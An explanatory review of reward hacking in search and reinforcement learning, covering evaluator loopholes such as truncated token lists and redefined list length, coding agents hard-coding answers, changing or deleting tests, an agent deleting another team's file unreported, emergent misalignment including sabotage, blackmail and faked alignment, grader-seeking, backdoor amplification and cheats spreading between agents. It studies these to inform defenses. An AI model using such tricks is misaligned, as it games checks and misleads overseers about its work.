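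AI judges often make the same mistakes, so checking each answer twice helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two checks that each pass one wrong answer in a thousand would together pass one in a million. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one increased the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, however, the same change reduced that share by a quarter and raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

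### When the route matters

If training and search turn the same base model into the same distribution of outputs, those outputs are equally harmful. The two methods can produce nearly the same distribution. Khalaf and colleagues showed that best-of-n sampling with a suitably random *n* comes within 0.007 nats of exponential tilting, the ideal result of reinforcement learning, when both reach the same average score. A developer who optimizes moderately for a flawed score should therefore expect similar damage from training and search.

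An equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, however. Take again a harmful output that the base model produces once in a million attempts. Best-of-100 sampling returns it at most once in 10,000 uses, with a KL divergence of at most 3.62 nats. A trained model that has moved the same 3.62 nats could produce it about 31% of the time. To see why, let *h* be the new probability of the harmful output, and leave the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. The KL divergence is then

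*h* ln(*h*/0.000001) + (1 − *h*) ln((1 − *h*)/0.999999),

which equals 3.62 when *h* is about 0.31. This is the worst case, and training would do this only if its reward strongly favoured the harmful output. But KL divergence is an average, so it permits a large change in one rare behaviour as long as the rest stays much the same. Best-of-n sampling limits the change for every output separately.

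Systems with the same measured ability can also depend on their verifiers to very different degrees. In the earlier example, two models both solve 63% of problems, one on the first attempt and the other with a hundred attempts and a perfect verifier. If both instead use a verifier that accepts one in a thousand wrong answers, the first model returns a wrong answer 0.04% of the time and the second 6% of the time, about 160 times as often. The gap narrows if the stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. Iyengar measured wrong answers being accepted at rates of 31% for the stronger model and 1.5% for the weaker one. At those rates, the two models would return wrong answers 11% and 55% of the time. Neither would return any with a proof checker that never accepts a false proof.

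## How evolutionary search and trained agents cheat

An early case of reward hacking in programming came from GenProg, a system that made random changes to faulty software and kept the versions that passed its tests. When GenProg worked on a sorting program, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list. The tests only checked that the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests that this may be the first recorded case.

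GenProg changed code at random, using no knowledge of what sorting is for. AI agents that now write code also cheat, but they first read a description of the task and may be able to work out what the test's author wanted.

### A program that won by discarding nothing

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores some of its calculations about every token (a word or part of a word) to avoid repeating them. This store, called the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to find a rule for discarding most of the cache while harming the model's answers as little as possible.

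Each candidate was a short program in which one part scored the importance of every token and the other returned a list of the tokens to keep. A language model wrote the changes between versions. The evaluator then tried each program on part of RULER, a set of tests that mostly ask a model to find facts in a long text.

The researchers ran the search four times from the same simple starting program, for 500 rounds each. In two of the runs, the best programs were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens, yet they scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. The researchers found this suspicious, checked which tokens the programs kept, and found that both had kept all of them.

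The cause was a few missing characters at the end of one line. The original program kept the *k* best tokens by rearranging the list to put them last, then cutting off everything before them. The evolved programs lacked the characters that made the cut, so they returned the whole list in a different order. The surrounding software relied on each program to stay within its budget, and the evaluator never checked the list's length, so keeping every token was close to the best a program could do.

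After the researchers restored the cut, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best rule. The cheat had made a mediocre program and a very bad one look equally good, because a model that keeps every token gives the same answers however important the program rates each token. Once a program cheats this way, selection can no longer improve its scoring rule.

A cheat also displaced a real discovery in a longer run. By round 1,073, the search had found a program that used the same three signals as the researchers' best rule and scored 90.7, half a point below it. By round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had taken the lead by dropping the same cut. This time, comments in the file marked the section containing the cut as off limits, but the search software didn't enforce them and its instructions to the language model didn't mention them. The search discarded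 the earlier program, which the researchers reported as the run's real result.

Poudel and colleagues now have the evaluator mark a program as invalid if it returns the wrong number of tokens, instead of giving it a low score.

### A list with a false length

A length check works only if the program can't influence the measurement. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolutionary program search. AlphaEvolve can't edit the function that scores its programs, but one user reported that it had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length".

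In Python, a program can define its own kind of list and choose what number the standard length function returns for it. Suppose an evaluator uses that function to award one point for each item in a list. A program could return a list of ten items for which the function gives a length of a thousand, and it would get a thousand points without changing the evaluator.

Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". An AI critic checked the setup for known loopholes before each experiment. This helped, but new cheats still emerged during the runs. Users often began with a short exploratory run, checked the results, and restarted with a better evaluator.

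### How a population can inherit a cheat

Evolutionary search builds new programs from its highest scorers, so it can copy a cheat into later rounds, whereas in best-of-n sampling a cheat affects only the answer that contains it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) argues that one undetected cheat with an inflated score can dominate the choice of programs to build on and make the rest of the search effectively meaningless.

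A cheat could spread quickly under the search's settings. The search keeps several separate groups of at most five programs each. 70% of the time, it picks the next parent from the top fifth of a group, which is a single program when the group is full. A cheat with the highest score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the new programs in its group. After every 50 new programs, the search also copies the highest-scoring programs into neighbouring groups.

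Ishibashi and colleagues tested this kind of search on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636. Some programs scored more than ten billion, which is impossible because no circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5.

In other runs, a second AI agent inspected each program and excluded suspected cheats from the pool of parents. It flagged 7.8% of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models cheat more. The evidence for this as a general rule is weak, because it comes from two models, one problem and two runs per setup. The inspector also ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which might have missed subtle cheats.

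The results don't support the strongest version of the inheritance argument either. Without inspection, GPT-5.2-Codex still found valid solutions scoring 2.63599 in both setups. With inspection, its best solutions scored 2.63599 and 2.63110. So the search could find excellent answers despite the cheats, perhaps because it found them before the cheats had spread. These cheats were also easy to remove afterwards because the researchers could ignore any score above 3, but a false score of 2.64 would have been much harder to notice.

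### Agents that learned to cheat

Reinforcement learning produces similar failures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising behaviour from AI systems. In one, researchers trained agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy. Some enemies had shields that grew back, so the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let the shields recover, and damage them again.

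In another experiment, people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one where it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

The robot could fool its judges without any idea of what they could see, because training had tried many movements and reinforced the ones that people preferred. Dharna and colleagues likewise note that agents playing the game NetHack, which collected points by killing monsters near the start instead of trying to finish, had no way of knowing that this was undesirable. Trained systems can therefore find a flaw by accident, just as GenProg did.

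### How often coding agents cheat

Coding agents start with much more information. For EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues tested agents on 154 hard problems from programming contests. For each one, the agent got a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, some of the tests and the script that ran them. The agent had ten minutes and could read or change any file. It didn't know that the researchers had held back up to ten more tests. To detect cheating, the researchers used these hidden tests, a check for changes to the test files, and AI judges, then reviewed the suspicious cases themselves.

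Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. On some of these, a program written without cheating had almost no chance of passing. Each cell in the table gives the rate on the 145 clear problems, then the rate on the nine ambiguous ones.

| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
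| Wrote in answers to particular tests | 0.7%, 44.4% | 2.1%, 33.3% | 0%, 22.2% |
| Changed the tests | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.7%, 0% |
| Used a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7%, 11.1% | 20.7%, 22.2% | 0%, 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 3.4%, 0% |

Gabor and colleagues count only the first two rows as reward hacking. A shortcut that solves small cases properly and returns zero for all large ones could be an honest best effort. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed even the hidden tests. Gemini deleted the test file only after its correct solutions had passed, probably because it was trained to tidy up.

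Agents cheated far more often when the honest route was blocked, although Codex's 44.4% is only four of nine ambiguous problems. The models in the table are also old. In a separate setup, the researchers tested later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear overall trend over time. Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less, but they also solved more of the problems, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

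Newer figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

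OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, also lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Rates vary so much between trained models, even from the same company, that knowing a system is a trained agent does little to help predict how often it will cheat.

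### Why the rates can't settle the comparison

No study appears to have measured cheating by evolutionary search and by trained agents on the same tasks with the same flawed evaluator. The published rates are also hard to compare because EvilGenie and Gray Swan count finished attempts, while Ishibashi and colleagues count candidates, most of which a search discards.

This difference matters because, as with Turner's planner, more candidates mean more chances of finding a flaw. If one independent candidate in a thousand contains an undetected cheat that outscores every honest program, a search through 500 candidates has a 39% chance of returning a cheat, compared with 0.1% for a single attempt. In Poudel's study, two of the four short runs ended with a cheat in the lead, but that doesn't mean half the candidates cheated.

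A fair test would use one language model on the same tasks both as an agent that makes a single attempt and as the source of changes in an evolutionary search. It would then compare how often each method returns a program that cheats.

### Accidents and deliberate cheating

GenProg's random edits to a program can't take account of a rule, but an agent that has read the rule can choose to follow or break it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how instructions affect cheating, using 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when given no instruction about cheating, and in 8.5% when given a strict instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure.

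Four models cheated more often when warned against it, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from one method to another. An agent's ability to read rules therefore gives developers another way to reduce cheating, but it may also help the agent find a method the rules didn't cover.

It is harder to establish what an agent knows when it cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to the news site CyberScoop, the models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. They might have been hiding something they recognised as cheating, or they might have thought the method was allowed. The institute found no link between cheating and capability, which conflicts with Ishibashi's comparison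 of two models. Its researchers suspect that the cheating results from how developers train the models.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and for any steps it took to avoid detection. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR includes only cases where something went wrong.

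Evolutionary search no longer has to rely on random changes, since a language model often writes them. The missing cut in the KV-cache programs could have been an ordinary mistake, and the model that made it was running with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. A list with a false length is harder to explain as a mistake, because it takes several lines of code that work together. Bäuerle and colleagues think that AlphaEvolve's cheats can be particularly ingenious because a language model writes them. But an AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, and selection could find a very rare one, so an ingenious cheat doesn't prove that the model set out to cheat.

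It is unclear whether a better model would reduce cheating in evolutionary search. Poudel and colleagues recommend a reasoning model because they expect it to stay within limits that the software doesn't enforce. Ishibashi and colleagues found more cheating with their stronger model. Both could be right, since a model that understands rules better may also be better at finding loopholes.

Developers have begun to train models specifically for this role. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to draft, improve, debug and combine programs, and then did the same tasks inside an evolutionary search. If the evaluators used in training and in the search shared a flaw, the model could learn to exploit it during training. The search would then start with a model that could already exploit the flaw, instead of relying on a chance mutation to find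 it.

### Evolving a model's weights

The closest thing to a matched comparison concerns two ways of training the same model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which apply the idea of evolution to a model's weights instead of to programs. In each round, the method makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of small random numbers, *ε*, to the weights of each. It scores the copies and updates the original:

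new weights = old weights + *α* × the average of (*Z* × *ε*) over the copies.

Here *Z* is how far a copy's reward was above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and *α* sets the size of the step. Each step moves the model towards changes that earned above-average rewards and away from those that earned below-average ones. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which compares attempts within a group and which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model.

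Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so a wrong answer of the right length would earn the full reward. They trained the model on two questions, 3 + 5 and a logic puzzle about penguins, and tested it on eight others. They ran each setup with four random seeds.

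GRPO sometimes cheated by producing a few nonsense symbols when the training had no penalty, or a very small one, for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies had no such penalty, reached similar rewards, and didn't cheat in any of the reported runs.

The researchers suggest two reasons. First, GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives it many chances to come across a symbol that earns a high reward. Evolution strategies instead change the weights at random before the model answers, and each altered copy then always picks its most probable next word. Second, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, evolution strategies maximise the average reward of the altered copies, so a cheat that works only with very precise weights will score badly.

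Suppose an honest model and all its altered copies score 0.9. A cheating model scores 1, but only a quarter of its altered copies still cheat successfully and score 1, while the rest score 0.3. Its copies then average 0.475, so the method favours the honest model. If 95% of the copies cheated successfully, they would average 0.965, and the method would favour the cheating model. Averaging therefore protects against fragile cheats but not sturdy ones. The KV-cache cheat was sturdy in a similar sense, since it worked however the program scored the tokens.

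This small experiment tested one model and one simple kind of cheat. GRPO also stopped cheating when the researchers increased its penalty, and with one such setting it averaged a reward of 0.911, close to the 0.919 of the best evolution strategies setup. Qiu and colleagues say there still needs to be direct evidence for their broader explanation, that random changes to the weights smooth out an uneven reward.

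No later comparison appears to have repeated the test for cheating. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares how evolution strategies and GRPO change a model's weights. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) extends Qiu's work to more datasets and reports that evolution strategies can make a model lose abilities it had. Switching to evolution strategies to avoid reward hacking might therefore damage the model in another way, and there isn't yet good evidence that the switch prevents cheating on harder tasks.

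## Whether cheating stays in the output or changes the system

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so if it returns a program that cheats, the developer can delete the program, fix the test and start again with a model that is no more likely to cheat than before. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If some of those attempts cheated, the trained model will cheat more often, even if the developer later deletes every cheating program it wrote.

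How much this matters depends on what a model learns when training rewards a cheat. It could learn a trick that works on one faulty test, or a broader habit that affects its behaviour elsewhere.

### When a model that learns to cheat gets worse in other ways

The best-known test of this came from the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training process. The tasks had flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The models learned about possible cheats from made-up documents in earlier training or from hints in the prompt.

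After the models learned to cheat on coding tests, they also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

Anthropic reduced the effect in three ways: stopping the models from learning to cheat, adding safety training on a wide range of situations, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable. With it, the model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour mostly doesn't spread to other situations.

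In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems to require wrong answers, so an honest program would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran, or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time.

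The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which an AI auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. In another test, the model learned that a company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it had information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In the last test, the model played a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

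Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat, or in models trained on a repaired version of the tasks. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, which included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", still cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to. The same cheats can therefore change a model in different ways, depending on the instructions it is given during training.

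### A remedy that failed

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the prompts during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could acquire the same protection beforehand. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as made-up articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. After training on them, the model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating.

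The remedy seemed to work until the researchers ran the reinforcement learning. The four runs that began with the documents meant to protect the model ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, this one gives the largest difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The documents had already made the model behave worse in the blackmail test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

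Training documents can influence what a model learns from cheating. In a separate experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents began to reason this way more often after it learned to cheat, while the original model did not. The researchers suspect that ordinary training text already links cheating with bad character, and that a relatively small set of documents can add a link but not remove one. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might remove the existing link.

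### How general is the effect?

Other experiments have had weaker results. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated by changing tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active, and a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat sabotaged oversight more often.

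A team at AISI tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiment with four open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, the models reliably learned to cheat, but only some became more broadly misaligned, and not in every run. Jose and Stastny add that the AISI team saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "highly generalizable", which is too strong for these results. Learned cheating can spread to unrelated behaviour, but how far it spreads varies between models and between runs.

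### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit is reward hacking, even if it has no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to earn a reward.

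In one example, someone asked a model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents with opposite claims. One set claimed that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while the company's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other set claimed the reverse. Then they calculated

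grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops.

For instance, if the two copies used comprehensions 70% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. If the documents simply made comprehensions more likely in general, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. A model that sided with the company's leaders would have a negative gap.

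The researchers applied this to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leaders, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. What the documents had taught the model about the grader strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference to the early version. A developer who tested the late version with a grader that rewarded honesty might wrongly conclude that the model would be honest everywhere.

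Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The retrained model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 trained the same way, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned cheating less deeply.

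The evidence that the gap grew during o3's training comes from one run. The only attempt so far to repeat the finding, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking is therefore a possible result of this kind of training, but there isn't enough evidence to say it is a usual one.

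### Why training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

In these experiments, training spread behaviour that developers never asked for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains how this can happen using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population.

Give every output a trait score *s*, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let *ω* be the probability of that output after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of *ω* is 1, because probabilities always add up to 1. The average trait score then changes by

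Cov(*ω*, *s*) = average of (*ω* × *s*) − average of *s*,

where both averages are over the model's outputs before the step. Suppose 20% of outputs are flattering, and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as probable. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering outputs rises to 24%. The reward doesn't appear in the equation. It makes no difference whether the developer rewarded flattery or whether flattering answers happened to be correct more often.

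To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer suggested by another person, and training rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When they were mostly right, agreeing with them usually earned a reward, even though training never rewarded agreement itself. The researchers measured how strongly a wrong suggestion influenced the model's answers. The Price equation closely matched how this influence changed during training.

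Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for hidden aims, is studying the same problem more broadly. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer who knew which pressure was responsible for a bad behaviour could change that pressure, instead of training against each bad behaviour after it appeared. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

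*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them can receive 100 steps of reinforcement. With a hundred kinds, it can receive only ten. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, can help on every task, so training can reinforce it for all 1,000 steps in both cases. In the model, if the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking prevails over the narrower tricks even when it is very rare at first.

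Both conclusions are uncomfortable for developers, who train models on varied tasks to make them more useful. Hubinger and colleagues had expected varied tasks to favour internal search for much the same reason.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group. In each batch of training, the weight of a behaviour (on a logarithmic scale) increases by

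*c* × (share of attempts that show the behaviour) × (average advantage of those attempts).

The advantage is an attempt's reward relative to the rest of its group, and *c* depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that never occurs can't become more common, however large its reward would be. The Beam researchers could predict a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning more accurately by combining how common each behaviour was beforehand with its advantage under the reward.

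GRPO also has a natural stopping point. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, once every attempt in a group cheated successfully, all the attempts had the same reward, so none had an advantage and the weights stopped changing. In the runs that began with documents, misalignment then stopped rising too.

The same process could spread good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI have studied whether a model behaves better in general when it is trained with reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk.

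### How search results enter the weights

Developers often train models on what a search finds. Best-of-n sampling requires generating *n* answers for each question, which takes a lot of compute. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) notes that several research groups have therefore trained models to produce the kind of answer the search would select directly.

This is distillation of search, and it usually works as a loop. The model writes, say, 16 programs for each problem. A verifier runs them and selects one that passes. The developer trains the model to write programs like the selected ones on its first attempt. The trained model writes the candidates for the next round. AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player through a similar loop, with the rules of chess as a verifier that never records a false win.

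If the verifier is flawed, some of the selected programs will cheat. A few rounds of training can make a rare cheat common, as with the one-in-a-million harmful answer earlier.

Developers can remove the cheats they recognise before training, but the model still learns whatever else the remaining programs have in common. Suppose 10% of a model's programs leave out a security check that the tests don't cover. These programs are simpler, so 60% of them pass the tests, compared with 40% of the others. None of the programs cheats. If the model learns to copy the passing programs exactly, the share without the security check rises to 14% after one round. If the pass rates stay the same, it reaches 46% after five rounds and more than 85% after ten. Inspecting the training data for cheating would not catch this.

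Correct answers can also hide deliberate tampering. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a backdoor that trained models to consult an attacker's tool, which gave correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate of this behaviour from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on familiar tasks.

Penalising the cheats that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, GRAFT. The model still learns from detected cheats, but what it learns is stored in a separate set of weights, which the developer removes after training. Removing them can also prevent cheats that the monitor never detected, presumably because the model had stored related cheats together. So far the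 researchers have tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Comparing a trained model with a search also requires knowing whether training gave the model something new. If reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more likely, a search using the original model could find the same answers, including the same cheats.

Yue and colleagues started a dispute about this in 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when each model had many attempts and needed only one to succeed. They concluded that this training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

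Bagirov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The table gives the share of problems solved with one attempt and with 128.

| Test | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before training | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 21.1% | 25.7% | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.1% | 26.8% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

Training makes some correct answers more likely and others much rarer. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the figure falls to 12%. The model may still be able to solve the problem, but it would need many more attempts.

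Later papers have suggested that the narrowing comes from how developers train models. Bagirov and colleagues cite some researchers who blame a lack of variety in the training problems, and others who blame the way training reinforces successful attempts. They propose rewarding the model for the best of several attempts instead of for each attempt separately. This improved the best score among several attempts by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. The choice of reward also made a large difference. The figures in the table come from a reward for the share of tests a program passed. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test, the trained model solved 9.2% of CodeContests problems on one attempt, less than half as many as before training.

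Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training raises this to one in two. The original model could already produce the answer, but it had only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so in 128 attempts. For practical purposes, the trained model can do something new. Reinforcement learning can also take a system far beyond its starting point, as it did with AlphaZero, which began with random play. Yue and Bagirov studied particular training runs on particular language models, so their results don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

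If training mostly amplifies existing behaviour, developers can look for cheating and other dangerous behaviour before training by sampling the original model many times. They would need about 1,500 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of attempts, and they would need a way to recognise it. A search using the original model could produce the same behaviour, but only training would make it common.

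### Cheating that spreads without training

Even without further training, the effects of a cheat can also last beyond the answer that contained it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all based on models with fixed weights. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

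Only 7% of the agents broke the rule when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file. The file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures come from one OpenAI model, and results for other models differed. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so which models copy cheats most often may depend on the experiment.

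Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The file labelled nearly all of these cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents could take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed, and could learn from any cheat how to get past the test. Both explanations have some support. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The label therefore mattered, but most agents still used the method.

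The effect also carried over to new problems, though it depended on what an agent could still read. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect largely disappeared when the conversation ended, whereas a change to a model's weights will carry over into every new conversation.

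Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so one cheating agent doesn't always lead others to cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it's unclear how often cheating would start in real use.

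### When search leaves no lasting trace

A search can find a cheat without lasting effects if nobody trains a model on its outputs, the search keeps no shared memory, and no other agent copies the cheat. An isolated use of best-of-n sampling can meet all three conditions.

The ban on training has to cover later models as well as the one that did the search. A program that wins a search may end up in a public collection of code, and another company may train a model on that collection years later.

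Shared memory includes saved programs, written notes and lists of rejected attempts. Evolutionary search needs a memory while it runs, but the developer can delete the saved programs afterwards. Keeping the rejected programs as a warning to later agents could backfire, as it did with Vaid's reviewer.

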